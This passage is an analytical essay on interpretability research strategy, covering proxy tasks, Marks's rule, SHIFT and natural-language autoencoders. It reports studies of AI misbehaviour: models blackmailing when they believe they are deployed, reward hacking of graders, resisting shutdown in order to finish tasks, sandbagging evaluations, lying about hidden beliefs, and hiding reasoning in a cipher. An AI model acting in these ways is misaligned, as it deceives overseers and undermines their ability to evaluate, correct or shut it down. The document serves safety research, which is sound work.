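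However, the formula counts all good ideas equally, while people usually defend basic science by arguing that a few slow ideas are worth more than all the others. The team concedes that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much priority to give such work. It replies that researchers can treat the deadline as a decision point and try several two-week approaches to the same hard problem. That would leave room for an ambitious question, but not for an approach that takes months to show any result.

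### Jack Lindsey's less structured approach

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic follows its curiosity more freely. According to Google DeepMind's description, which draws partly on Lindsey's own account, the team picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries features, probes, steering and anything else until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result but not very helpful during the search, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

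A project led by Christina Lu began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers experimented for a month or two without a precise goal, and then found that the direction accounting for the most variation in their data seemed to represent this character. They needed this finding before they could set a measurable task, which was to test whether holding the direction at a high value made the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. A strict two-week limit with one extension might have ended the project before the discovery.

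The Sonnet 4.5 audit also started with curiosity. Google DeepMind's team uses it as the main illustration of its own principles, including the value of proxy tasks, but Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if it steered the model towards believing it was in real use. When the team did this, the model blackmailed more often. The audit is therefore good evidence for using simple methods and choosing an important setting, but poor evidence that researchers need to define a task before they start.

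Optimising for the final result would also have ruined the experiment, because the vector that caused the most blackmail might simply have made the model malicious. The researchers needed to check separately that a vector suppressed the model's suspicion of being tested, and to measure the rate of misbehaviour without optimising for it. That check alone wasn't enough to choose a vector, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail.

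Google DeepMind's team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful but doubts that most researchers should copy its approach. The group is often among the first to look inside a new frontier model, and it can read private records of the model's training. Almost any investigation could therefore turn up something new, so the group has less need to abandon ideas quickly. A student with an open model that thousands of people have already studied is in a much weaker position. The team also credits the group's good judgement about which clues to follow, a skill beginners have had little time to develop. It recommends that early-stage researchers choose a tentative task, explore it for a few days and then change it if necessary.

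### The case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied to the pragmatic turn within days. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two reasons to aim for a full understanding of neural networks. The first is that understanding a model's mechanisms could distinguish explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as scheming and honest cooperation. Gao compares this to debugging software. A programmer can print a few values and guess at the cause of a bug, or can use a debugger to watch the program run, which often reveals several false assumptions at once.

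Gao's second reason is that AGI will probably be very different from current models. If researchers know only that a safety method works, a change may break it without warning. Knowing why it works gives them a better idea of which changes would break it.

Gao agrees with Google DeepMind's team that research needs good feedback, but he would measure understanding directly. One test replaces a feature's activations with the values that a written explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another disables everything outside a proposed circuit and checks whether the circuit still produces the behaviour. Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones and gradually make them stricter. He admits this creates an incentive problem, because a circuit that passes a stricter test can look no more impressive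 than an earlier one that passed an easier test.

Gao's main evidence of progress is that researchers can now explain a model's behaviour with much smaller circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model works out which person a sentence refers to. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the multi-layer perceptrons. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, using a slightly stricter test.

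The comparison is less favourable than it sounds because Gao's team trained new models with very few connections so that the circuits would be simple, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing model. Neurons picked at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than the ones in the published circuits. Gao acknowledges both points and says that the method can't scale to frontier models. He hopes that fully understanding a model on the scale of GPT-1 (OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018) would show researchers how to understand the next model.

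One reader objected that nobody could fully understand a large model, because it contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere in the network that might change the answer. If they settled for good but incomplete arguments, the reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The reader still wanted people to pursue most of these agendas, because they seem more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

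Another reader saw a limit to pragmatic methods. If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, they may reward the model for hiding deception from the probe. A deeper understanding of the model might let them find and fix the cause of the deception, and might be harder for the model to evade. This is plausible, but Gao's current circuits are far too small to test it.

Google DeepMind's team doubts that full understanding is achievable. One obstacle it cites is self-repair: when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, so experiments give misleading results. Another is superposition, although the 2026 research on neurons suggests that this may be a smaller problem than the team thought.

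### Could anyone have planned Newton's discoveries?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a broader objection in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He expects that reasoning about theories of change, comparative advantage and ten-year deadlines steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them.

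People remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, so these examples, like the history of probes, can't show how often curiosity-driven research succeeds. Ngo is still right that strictly requiring a theory of change would have excluded some of the most valuable research in history. Google DeepMind's exploratory projects partly avoid this problem because they can begin without a theory of change for the particular idea, but they still need a safety-relevant setting and an early result.

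The rest of Ngo's comment criticises what he calls a "marginalist" mindset in AI safety, a word he later regretted because it covered two different complaints. The first is that some people no longer try to make models safer and mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians or company leaders. The second is that others do try, but with an engineering approach that looks for whatever works. Ngo wants more scientific work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance that a solution will hold. He places pragmatic interpretability mostly in the engineering group but fears that it could drift towards persuasion. For example, research on stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested could help fix a model or just produce more convincing evidence that models are dangerous.

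Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from marginal improvements, and that many people believe such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo thinks engineering approaches can help only with luck and can also do harm, though he doesn't claim that everyone will die without a deep theory of intelligence. Their disagreement is therefore largely about how hard it is to make AI safe, and comparing interpretability projects couldn't settle that.

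Curiosity has risks too. Another commenter pointed out that it drove much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning researchers put this aside to pursue measurable performance. If he is right, the history of AI also shows the risk of proxy tasks, because researchers kept improving their scores without learning how their systems worked.

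### Research that seeks both understanding and use

Donald Stokes, an American political scientist, argued in his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant* that understanding and usefulness are not opposite ends of one scale. As Orange Pill Wiki's *Pasteur's Quadrant* explains, he treated them as two separate questions about any piece of research. Does it seek fundamental understanding, and does it consider practical use? The answers give four combinations, three of which carry the name of a famous scientist or inventor:

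| | Not guided by practical use | Guided by practical use |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Niels Bohr's work on the atom | Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
| **Does not seek fundamental understanding** | No famous name | Thomas Edison's inventions |

Pasteur wanted to solve practical problems of disease and to understand the organisms responsible. Stokes called this combination use-inspired basic research. *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a paper for ICML 2026, recommends it as a way out of the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. Researchers would choose practical problems and aim to understand them deeply. Ideally, their solutions would work in new situations, and the researchers would know where those solutions should and shouldn't work.

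Google's probes for cyber misuse illustrate the difference between a use-inspired project and a purely applied one. The product needed only a new probe design that handled long prompts better. In a use-inspired project, researchers would also study how a model represents harmful intent as a conversation gets longer, and try to predict which other changes would break the probe. If they predicted correctly, engineers could protect the product before the next failure.

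Google DeepMind's approach already includes part of this. The team allows projects whose main result is understanding, and a proxy task can test whether researchers have understood something. But the team also praises the Sonnet 4.5 audit because partial understanding was enough. The practical difference comes after a simple method has worked, when Google DeepMind's advice would often be to move on to the next problem and the ICML paper's would be to find out why the method worked.

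Stokes's scheme shows that a project can aim at both use and understanding, but not that combining them is the best way to spend a researcher's time. Pasteur, like Newton, is a famous success, so his example doesn't show how often the approach works, and a project with two aims can take longer than a project with one. The scheme is also hard to apply to ambitious interpretability. Gao wants to understand networks because he expects this to make AI safer, but that use is too distant to help him choose which circuit to study next.

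### Do proxy tasks crowd out understanding?

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh doubts that researchers can pursue both an understanding of models and a better score on a measure of safety. Pragmatic researchers have to compete with simpler methods that avoid the extra work of studying a model's internals. A project that teaches people something about models will therefore look like a failure if it loses to prompting. He expects that, over time, researchers will keep whatever improves a score and stop asking what they have learned, so he advises them to commit to one aim or the other.

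His example is a tool from Anthropic that turns activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, giving *r*(*z*). Training minimises the average of

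‖*h* − *r*(*z*)‖²,

so a description is good if it contains enough information to recover the original numbers. The team reports the result as the share of the variation in activations that the copies recover, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The tools in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore began by training the first copy on summaries of text that another Claude model had written. In some early runs without this preparation, the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. Even with the preparation, the writing got worse during training, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same. This supports part of yogesh's worry, since the score could improve while the explanations became harder to read. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues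 noticed the problem because they also measured readability and truth, and they tested the descriptions against facts they already knew. On most of these tests, the descriptions became more informative.

yogesh argues that the tool may fail both as science and as a safety measure. His first charge is mostly right. The researchers themselves call the part that writes the descriptions a "black box" and say that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence. It could also draw its own conclusions and describe thoughts that the original model never had. For example, it claimed that a prompt about a rabbit contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. Broad themes are more reliable than details, as are claims that recur across several tokens.

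The tool has still helped researchers learn about mechanisms. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 called the calculator but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that. The team then traced the computation with a more mechanistic method and found the same thing. In another test, a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers when the user had asked for an odd one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often, which is evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. However, the experiment was fragile, and the team could not reproduce the original behaviour through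 Anthropic's public service.

The safety results are better than yogesh suggests. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The tool had helped Anthropic find a specific problem to fix in a commercial model.

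The team also returned to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in its automatic grader. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with the new tool but no access to the training data found the model's hidden motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a clear improvement on a task where earlier tools had depended heavily on the training data, although the auditor still failed in most attempts.

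Real audits may be harder because the tool reads one layer at a time, and auditors of a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located a feature for the grader's flaws. A version trained on a later layer revealed individual habits but not the motivation behind them. When the auditor could search the early training data, ordinary searching worked well and the tool added nothing.

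The choice of layer drew on earlier research into how the model worked, which is also evidence against the idea that practical work and understanding have to compete. The tool is a poor example of research driven by a safety score, because it was trained for accurate reconstruction, much like an SAE, and the safety tests came later. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, well before Google DeepMind published its advice.

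yogesh's wider claim concerns which projects the field keeps, and one successful tool can't confirm or refute it. Anthropic published basic research on neurons in the same year, so the tool hasn't replaced such work there. A company with many researchers can support both, however. A student who needs one publication is more likely to drop a project that reveals something interesting but loses to a baseline.

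### What would separate these positions?

Famous successes do little to settle the question, because people on different sides can claim the same ones. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, for instance, began with curiosity and became an example of pragmatic research. Researchers also tend to simplify the history of projects that worked, and Google DeepMind describes several of its own examples as "stylised".

A mentoring programme could compare the two approaches more fairly by randomly assigning some teams to start from a proxy task and others to explore with a deadline, then having judges who don't know the assignments assess the results. The comparison would need many teams, since even with 50 in each group it would miss a true difference between success rates of 20% and 40% about four times in ten. It would also measure only what teams can achieve during the programme, which favours tasks with quick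 feedback.

A laboratory could test its time limit by continuing a random sample of the projects it would normally abandon after two weeks. If a fair number later succeeded, the limit would be too short. But rare breakthroughs would be almost impossible to study this way. If one abandoned project in 200 would have led to a breakthrough, the laboratory would need to continue about 600 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one. Whether rare discoveries justify curiosity-driven work may therefore remain a matter of judgement.

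Gao's prediction that understanding makes methods last longer is easier to check. Researchers could collect some safety methods that have a tested explanation of why they work and others that have only good results. Before the next generation of models came out, they would predict where each method would fail. They would then try the methods on the new models and record which ones still worked, how many failures they had predicted, and how much work each repair took. The results would support Gao and the ICML paper if the explained methods lasted longer or failed where researchers expected. They would support Google DeepMind's approach if engineers could rebuild the unexplained methods for each new model with little effort and notice failures in time. Companies release new models every few months, so the first results could arrive within a year.

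## How can a researcher tell in advance that a safety problem needs interpretability?

In 2025 Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, proposed as a rule of thumb that ordinary training will usually fix a model's fault better than interpretability will if people can easily make the model show the fault and can recognise it from the model's outputs. He defines interpretability narrowly, as techniques that rely on a person understanding the model's internal computation. This excludes ordinary probes and reading a model's written reasoning.

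Ordinary training needs inputs like those the model will get in use and a way to score its outputs, such as correct labels, expert demonstrations or graders. An algorithm then adjusts the model until its outputs score well. Marks thinks machine learning is very good at this, so a steering vector made from examples of good and bad behaviour is unlikely to beat training on the same examples. In AxBench, prompting and fine-tuning beat steering vectors, which fits his view.

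### Where ordinary training runs out

Marks thinks interpretability could help when a model knows something its overseers don't. Suppose a model writes code that cheats its tests too subtly for reviewers to notice. If the model knows it is cheating but won't admit it, researchers might still find that knowledge in its activations. In one of his examples, a chatbot's reply praises a user's pun and gives no sign that the praise is insincere. Its private reasoning, written in a simple letter-swapping cipher, dismisses the pun as overused.

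The other case for using interpretability is when researchers can't collect the data they need. For example, a hospital system might want a model to recognise pneumonia, but all its pneumonia X-rays come from one hospital and all its healthy X-rays from another. The model could learn to recognise the hospital instead. Fixing the data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

A more dangerous case is a model that behaves well until it is sure it has a real chance to escape human control. Any scenario that researchers invent may contain signs that the chance isn't real. They could instead try to suppress the model's suspicion by changing its internal activations, much as Anthropic did when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from the idea that it was being tested.

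In any of these cases, Marks advises researchers to try harder to get better data before turning to interpretability, because getting better data is often simpler.

### The biographies of professors and nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built a small version of the data problem. They trained a classifier to identify whether the person in a short biography was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that relied only on gender would get every training example right and half the test examples wrong.

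The team trained classifiers on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma 2 2B. They then applied a method they call SHIFT, which has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's decisions.
2. Have a person look at examples of text that activates each feature and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
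4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies, with those features still at zero.

For the first step, let *m* be the classifier's error on a biography and *a* the strength of a feature. The feature's effect is the change in error when its strength drops to zero:

effect = *m*(0) − *m*(*a*) ≈ −*a* × ∂*m*/∂*a*.

The approximation uses the slope of the error at *a* to estimate the effects of many features at once, which is much faster than switching off each feature separately. This step left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. The team judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant. Many had to do with gender.

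The results below are percentages on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 means it no longer relied on gender. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
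| Removing random features | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though it used no biographies of male nurses or female professors. It did need SAEs that researchers had already trained on other text. The concept bottleneck lets the classifier see only how strongly a text relates to a list of concepts. It also needed no balanced data, and on Gemma it came fairly close to SHIFT's performance.

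*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that the much simpler method of deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training biographies also worked. With this method, a classifier that used an early layer of Pythia reached 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% for the worst group. At the layer Marks and colleagues had used, the method gave only 86.5%, so it matches SHIFT only if researchers can choose the layer.

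The critique also suggests why deletion works. The ten SAE features closest to the model's input respond to individual words. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy before retraining, compared with 88.5% for removing all 55. SHIFT may therefore have been little more than an indirect way to delete gendered words.

Marks accepted the criticism. He wrote that the experiment showed that SHIFT can work, but not that it beats the alternatives, and that SHIFT might fail wherever deleting words fails. He pointed out that SHIFT still has one advantage, because it can reveal a misleading cue that nobody has noticed, while people can delete words only if they already know which ones are the problem. The experiment didn't really test this, because the researchers had built in the gender cue themselves.

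In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) later used a task where deleting words would be less suitable. They removed selected SAE features from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which reduced its racial and gender stereotypes about professions. The model could still recognise which demographic groups names suggested. Mueller had also worked on SHIFT. The result makes it more plausible that the approach can do more than filter words, though a stereotype about professions is still very different from a hidden plan to deceive.

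### A fault that researchers explained from the outside

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the shutdown experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which needed no access to the model's activations. The model requested maths problems one at a time. When it requested the third, a message warned that the next request would shut it down. If it made that request, it could never submit its answers. The team counted the model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem.

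The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when nobody had mentioned a shutdown beforehand, and in 84% when the user had asked it to allow one. In the other 16% of those runs, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. With the clearer prompt, which put the shutdown first, the model complied in every run, even when the team told it that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every one of 500 runs.

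To test this explanation, the team moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models then complied every time, as expected if the conflict between the two instructions had caused the earlier failures to comply. Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The new prompt also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes treated stopping as the way to accept the shutdown. This second change may account for some of the improvement.

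*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 similar trials on 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to. The two groups mostly agree on the cause, which they think is a drive to finish the task rather than a wish to survive.

One commenter on Google DeepMind's results thought this agreement missed the danger. The commenter argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task has inferred that staying on is useful, and that a more capable model could infer the same about many other unwanted actions, too many for developers to forbid in a prompt. This is a fair concern about future models, but it doesn't show that researchers needed interpretability here. They could produce the behaviour at will, read the model's reasons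 and test their explanation by changing a few sentences in the prompt.

*Would this change your answer?* found the same pattern across many behaviours. AI agents read transcripts of a model's behaviour and judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Some agents also had one of three tools for reading the model's activations, including an SAE and the tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. These agents predicted no better than agents with only the transcript. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

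That test favours simple methods, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit directly. Companies more often use these tools to find out what a model believed, and they have no such experiment for that. The researchers still recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

### Questions to ask about a project

Marks's rule and these two cases suggest four questions:

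1. Can people produce the fault on demand and recognise it from the outputs? If so, they should start with prompting, better data or further training.
2. If not, do they lack knowledge that the model has, or data that nobody can realistically collect?
3. Could a simple method fill the gap, such as asking the model, reading its reasoning, editing the prompt or deleting words?
4. Is there a case with a known answer on which to check the interpretability method?

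The last question goes beyond Marks's rule. If nobody can judge a model's outputs, it will often be hard to judge whether an interpretability method's findings about the model are correct.

Four possible projects show how the questions work:

| Project | Can people see the fault in the outputs? | What do they lack? | Best simple alternative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a model away from flattery | Usually | Little | Better training data | Try training first |
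| Lowering SAE reconstruction error | The project names no fault | Unclear | None to compare | Reject as stated |
| Detecting deliberate underperformance | No | Knowledge of what the model can do | Brief training on a correct answer | Promising but uncertain |
| Detecting lies the user can't check | No | Knowledge of what the model believes | Reading its reasoning | Best fit, but hard to test |

### Flattery and reconstruction error

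Researchers can measure some kinds of flattery, or sycophancy, entirely from outputs. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) does this by asking a model a question and then challenging its answer. The sycophancy rate is

(right answers the model changes to wrong ones) / (all first answers that were right).

If a model answers 80 questions correctly and then abandons 20 of those answers when challenged, its rate of abandoning correct answers is 25%. A model that ignored every objection would have a rate of zero, so researchers should also check that the model accepts valid corrections. Together, these two measurements give developers a clear signal to train on.

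Steering also reduced flattery in all 30 configurations tested in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), lowering the rate from 46.9% to 32.7% in one Llama model. But the comparison was with the same model without steering, so it doesn't show that steering beats training. The effect also isn't universal, since *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports no direction that could control whether two small models gave in to pressure. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) includes a better baseline, a prompt with examples of the model standing its ground, but the most important comparison for Marks's rule is with further training.

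It is less certain whether interpretability is needed when a question has no right answer, such as a request for an opinion on a business plan. Automatic graders trained on people's preferences can reward flattery, so further training with such a grader might make the flattery worse. Researchers could instead look inside the grader for the features that lead it to reward flattery and remove them with SHIFT. *Sparse Feature Circuits* had already proposed this, but the critics of its biography test knew of nobody who had tried it.

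Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error improves a tool without identifying a problem with a model, so a researcher can't use the questions to tell whether the work is worth doing. Reconstruction error can still limit a useful method, however. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted a model when they removed the part of its running total of activations that their SAEs had failed to capture. A researcher could improve the project by testing whether more accurate SAEs let SHIFT remove cues that it now misses, and treating the error as important only as far as it affects that result.

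### Deliberate underperformance

A model that *sandbags*, or hides its abilities in a test, can give the same wrong answers as a model that lacks those abilities. Developers who rely on the test might then release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The sandbagging model may represent internally that it could do better, which overseers don't know. Google DeepMind also thinks methods based on model internals may work well on this problem.

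Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested several ways to catch models that deliberately underperform. One team trained five models, two of which performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, which didn't know the password, had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models.

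The sandbagging models were hard to catch from their outputs because the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model. Probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one of them. But the first team had also given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which caused false alarms.

The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct example from a test restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test. This sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. A developer who just wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, and could use brief training instead of interpretability.

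There are two reasons not to rely on training to reveal a model's hidden abilities. First, training on one task did not reliably reveal hidden ability on another, so developers need correct answers for the task they care about, which they may not have if the task is beyond human experts. Second, a password-locked model's abilities may be easier to restore than those of a model that underperforms to protect its own goals.

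Newer methods haven't settled the question. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes add-ons that train a model to report what it has learned. Applied to the two sandbaggers from the game, they reported sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such report raises the probability only from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.330) / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) ≈ 19%.

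More reports from the same model would help less than they seem to, because the model may make similar errors each time. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that probes also vary between models and struggle with unfamiliar kinds of deception.

### Lies that the user cannot check

Marks's argument best fits a lie about something the user can't verify, because the outputs don't reveal the lie and the model contains the information the user lacks. Zhong and colleagues compared truthful explanations with false ones and found that asking the model works only if it answers honestly.

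In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. They began with models prompted to lie, then trained 13 model organisms to hide a belief. One believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

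Three of the detectors did not read the model's reasoning. Two were probes, and the third used the model's answers to unrelated questions. On prompted lies, their median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) was 0.81 to 0.85, where guessing would score 0.5. On trained lies, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

Part of the drop came from the alarm threshold, which the team set on ordinary text and which didn't work well on the trained models. One probe scored only 0.52, close to guessing, but still ranked lies above honest answers about 75% of the time, so the activations did contain some useful information.

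The fourth detector, another language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. By the third question, this simple method should rule out a more complicated one. But Cooney and colleagues kept only answers where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave this detector an advantage. It would be much less useful against a model that kept its lies out of its written reasoning.

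That choice was hard to avoid. To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to know what the model believes, which is what the detector is supposed to find out. They can test a detector only on lies they can identify in some other way. Cooney and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by checking whether the beliefs also affected unfamiliar tasks, as in the French translation. But a detector that passed might still miss lies that researchers could not identify in any other way.

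They conclude that detectors may already help as one of several tools in an audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A better probe might change this, but by Marks's narrow definition it would count as interpretability only if people understood what it was measuring.

### Objections to screening projects this way

SHIFT depended on work that would probably have failed these questions. The first researchers to train SAEs on language models weren't trying to fix a fault that ordinary training couldn't fix, and they had no clear task on which to compare SAEs with simpler methods. If everyone had followed the rule, Marks and colleagues might not have had the tool they needed. Marks's advice is for researchers who want to show practical uses of interpretability, so it need not apply to basic research. But he also finds some applications convincing that he can't justify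 with his own argument, which suggests that the rule may exclude good practical projects too.

Whether a problem needs interpretability can also change as models change. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with between two billion and a trillion parameters. All four detectors, including the one that read the reasoning, tended to work better on prompted lies by more capable models. A researcher might therefore start a project because a simple method fails, then find that the method works on the next model. Methods that rely on reading a model's reasoning could also stop working if future models learn to control what they write there, or stop reasoning in words. Researchers should repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. The need for interpretability is more likely to last when the obstacle doesn't depend on the model's abilities, as with the X-rays from two hospitals.

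Marks starts with what interpretability is good at and looks for problems that suit it. He concedes that this is somewhat odd, because people normally choose a problem and then look for the best tool. His approach makes sense for people who already have interpretability skills, but a problem can suit the tool without being important for safety. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* similarly criticizes research on separating concepts inside models. Researchers have separated gender from profession, and the fact that a city is Tokyo from the fact that it is in Asia. For safety, they would need to separate doing what people want from doing what looks good to people. Choosing the safety problem first would keep researchers focused on that harder distinction, though it might also lead an interpretability researcher to a problem that someone with other skills could solve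 better.

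## How should the field divide its people between long-term and short-term work?

A researcher who carefully checks that a project needs interpretability can still make a poor choice for the field, because others may have picked the same project for the same good reasons. Ten teams working on one promising problem may achieve little more than six would. So the number of people who should work on a long-term goal, such as reverse-engineering whole networks, depends partly on what everyone else is doing.

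In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists who could use either of two methods to find the structure of an important molecule. If every chemist picks the method with the better odds, nobody tries the other, even though the community would be more likely to succeed with some people on each. Kitcher argued that ambition can correct this, because a chemist who wants credit may do better with the less promising method, which fewer rivals are using. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that the scientific practice of giving all the credit to whoever finishes first can help to spread people efficiently, because society gains little when a second team makes the same discovery.

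### Ten teams and two kinds of work

An invented example shows how this works. Ten interpretability teams can choose practical work, which aims for useful results on today's models, or ambitious work, which aims for a full understanding of networks. If *n* teams choose practical work and *m* choose ambitious work, the chances of success are

*p* = 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and *a* = 0.3(1 − 0.5ᵐ).

However many teams join, the chance of success is at most 60% for practical work (*p*) and 30% for ambitious work (*a*). Each extra team halves the remaining gap to the limit for its kind of work. If the two kinds of work succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). In the table, teams doing the same kind of work share the credit equally, so each team's expected credit is *p*/*n* for practical work or *a*/*m* for ambitious work, where *n* and *m* are the numbers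 of teams doing each.

| Practical / ambitious teams | Chance of at least one success | Expected credit per practical team | Expected credit per ambitious team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0.599 | 0.060 | – |
| 9 / 1 | 0.659 | 0.067 | 0.150 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.688 | 0.075 | 0.113 |
| 7 / 3 | 0.702 | 0.085 | 0.088 |
| 6 / 4 | 0.706 | 0.098 | 0.070 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.703 | 0.116 | 0.058 |

If teams look only at the odds, all ten will choose practical work, which gives the field a 59.9% chance of success. The tenth practical team adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to that chance. If it were instead the only team doing ambitious work, it would have a 15% chance of succeeding. The best split is six practical teams and four ambitious ones.

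Teams that chase credit come close to the best split without anyone directing them. They settle at seven practical teams and three ambitious ones, where a practical team expects 0.085 in credit and would expect only 0.070 if it became the fourth ambitious team. The field loses less than half a percentage point compared with the best split, which is six practical teams and four ambitious ones.

This depends on fair credit. If ambitious work earns half as much credit for the same success, perhaps because it takes too long to help anyone get a job, the teams settle at 9/1 and the field's chance drops to 0.659. The opposite bias does much less harm here. If reviewers dismiss practical work as mere engineering and give it half credit, the teams settle at 5/5 and the chance is 0.703.

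The example measures only whether the field succeeds at least once. In AI safety, a second success would often be valuable too, because developers want safeguards that fail in different ways. This strengthens the case for spreading the teams. However, nobody assigns researchers across the whole field to achieve a good split, as a company can with its own staff.

### Races for credit

Real teams differ in ability, and changing topics costs them something. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why scientists chase big problems*, model a race in which the first scientist to solve a problem gets all the credit. A scientist with ability *h* who enters the race can expect

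*V* × *h*/*H* − *x* × *h* × *d*/*H* − *F*,

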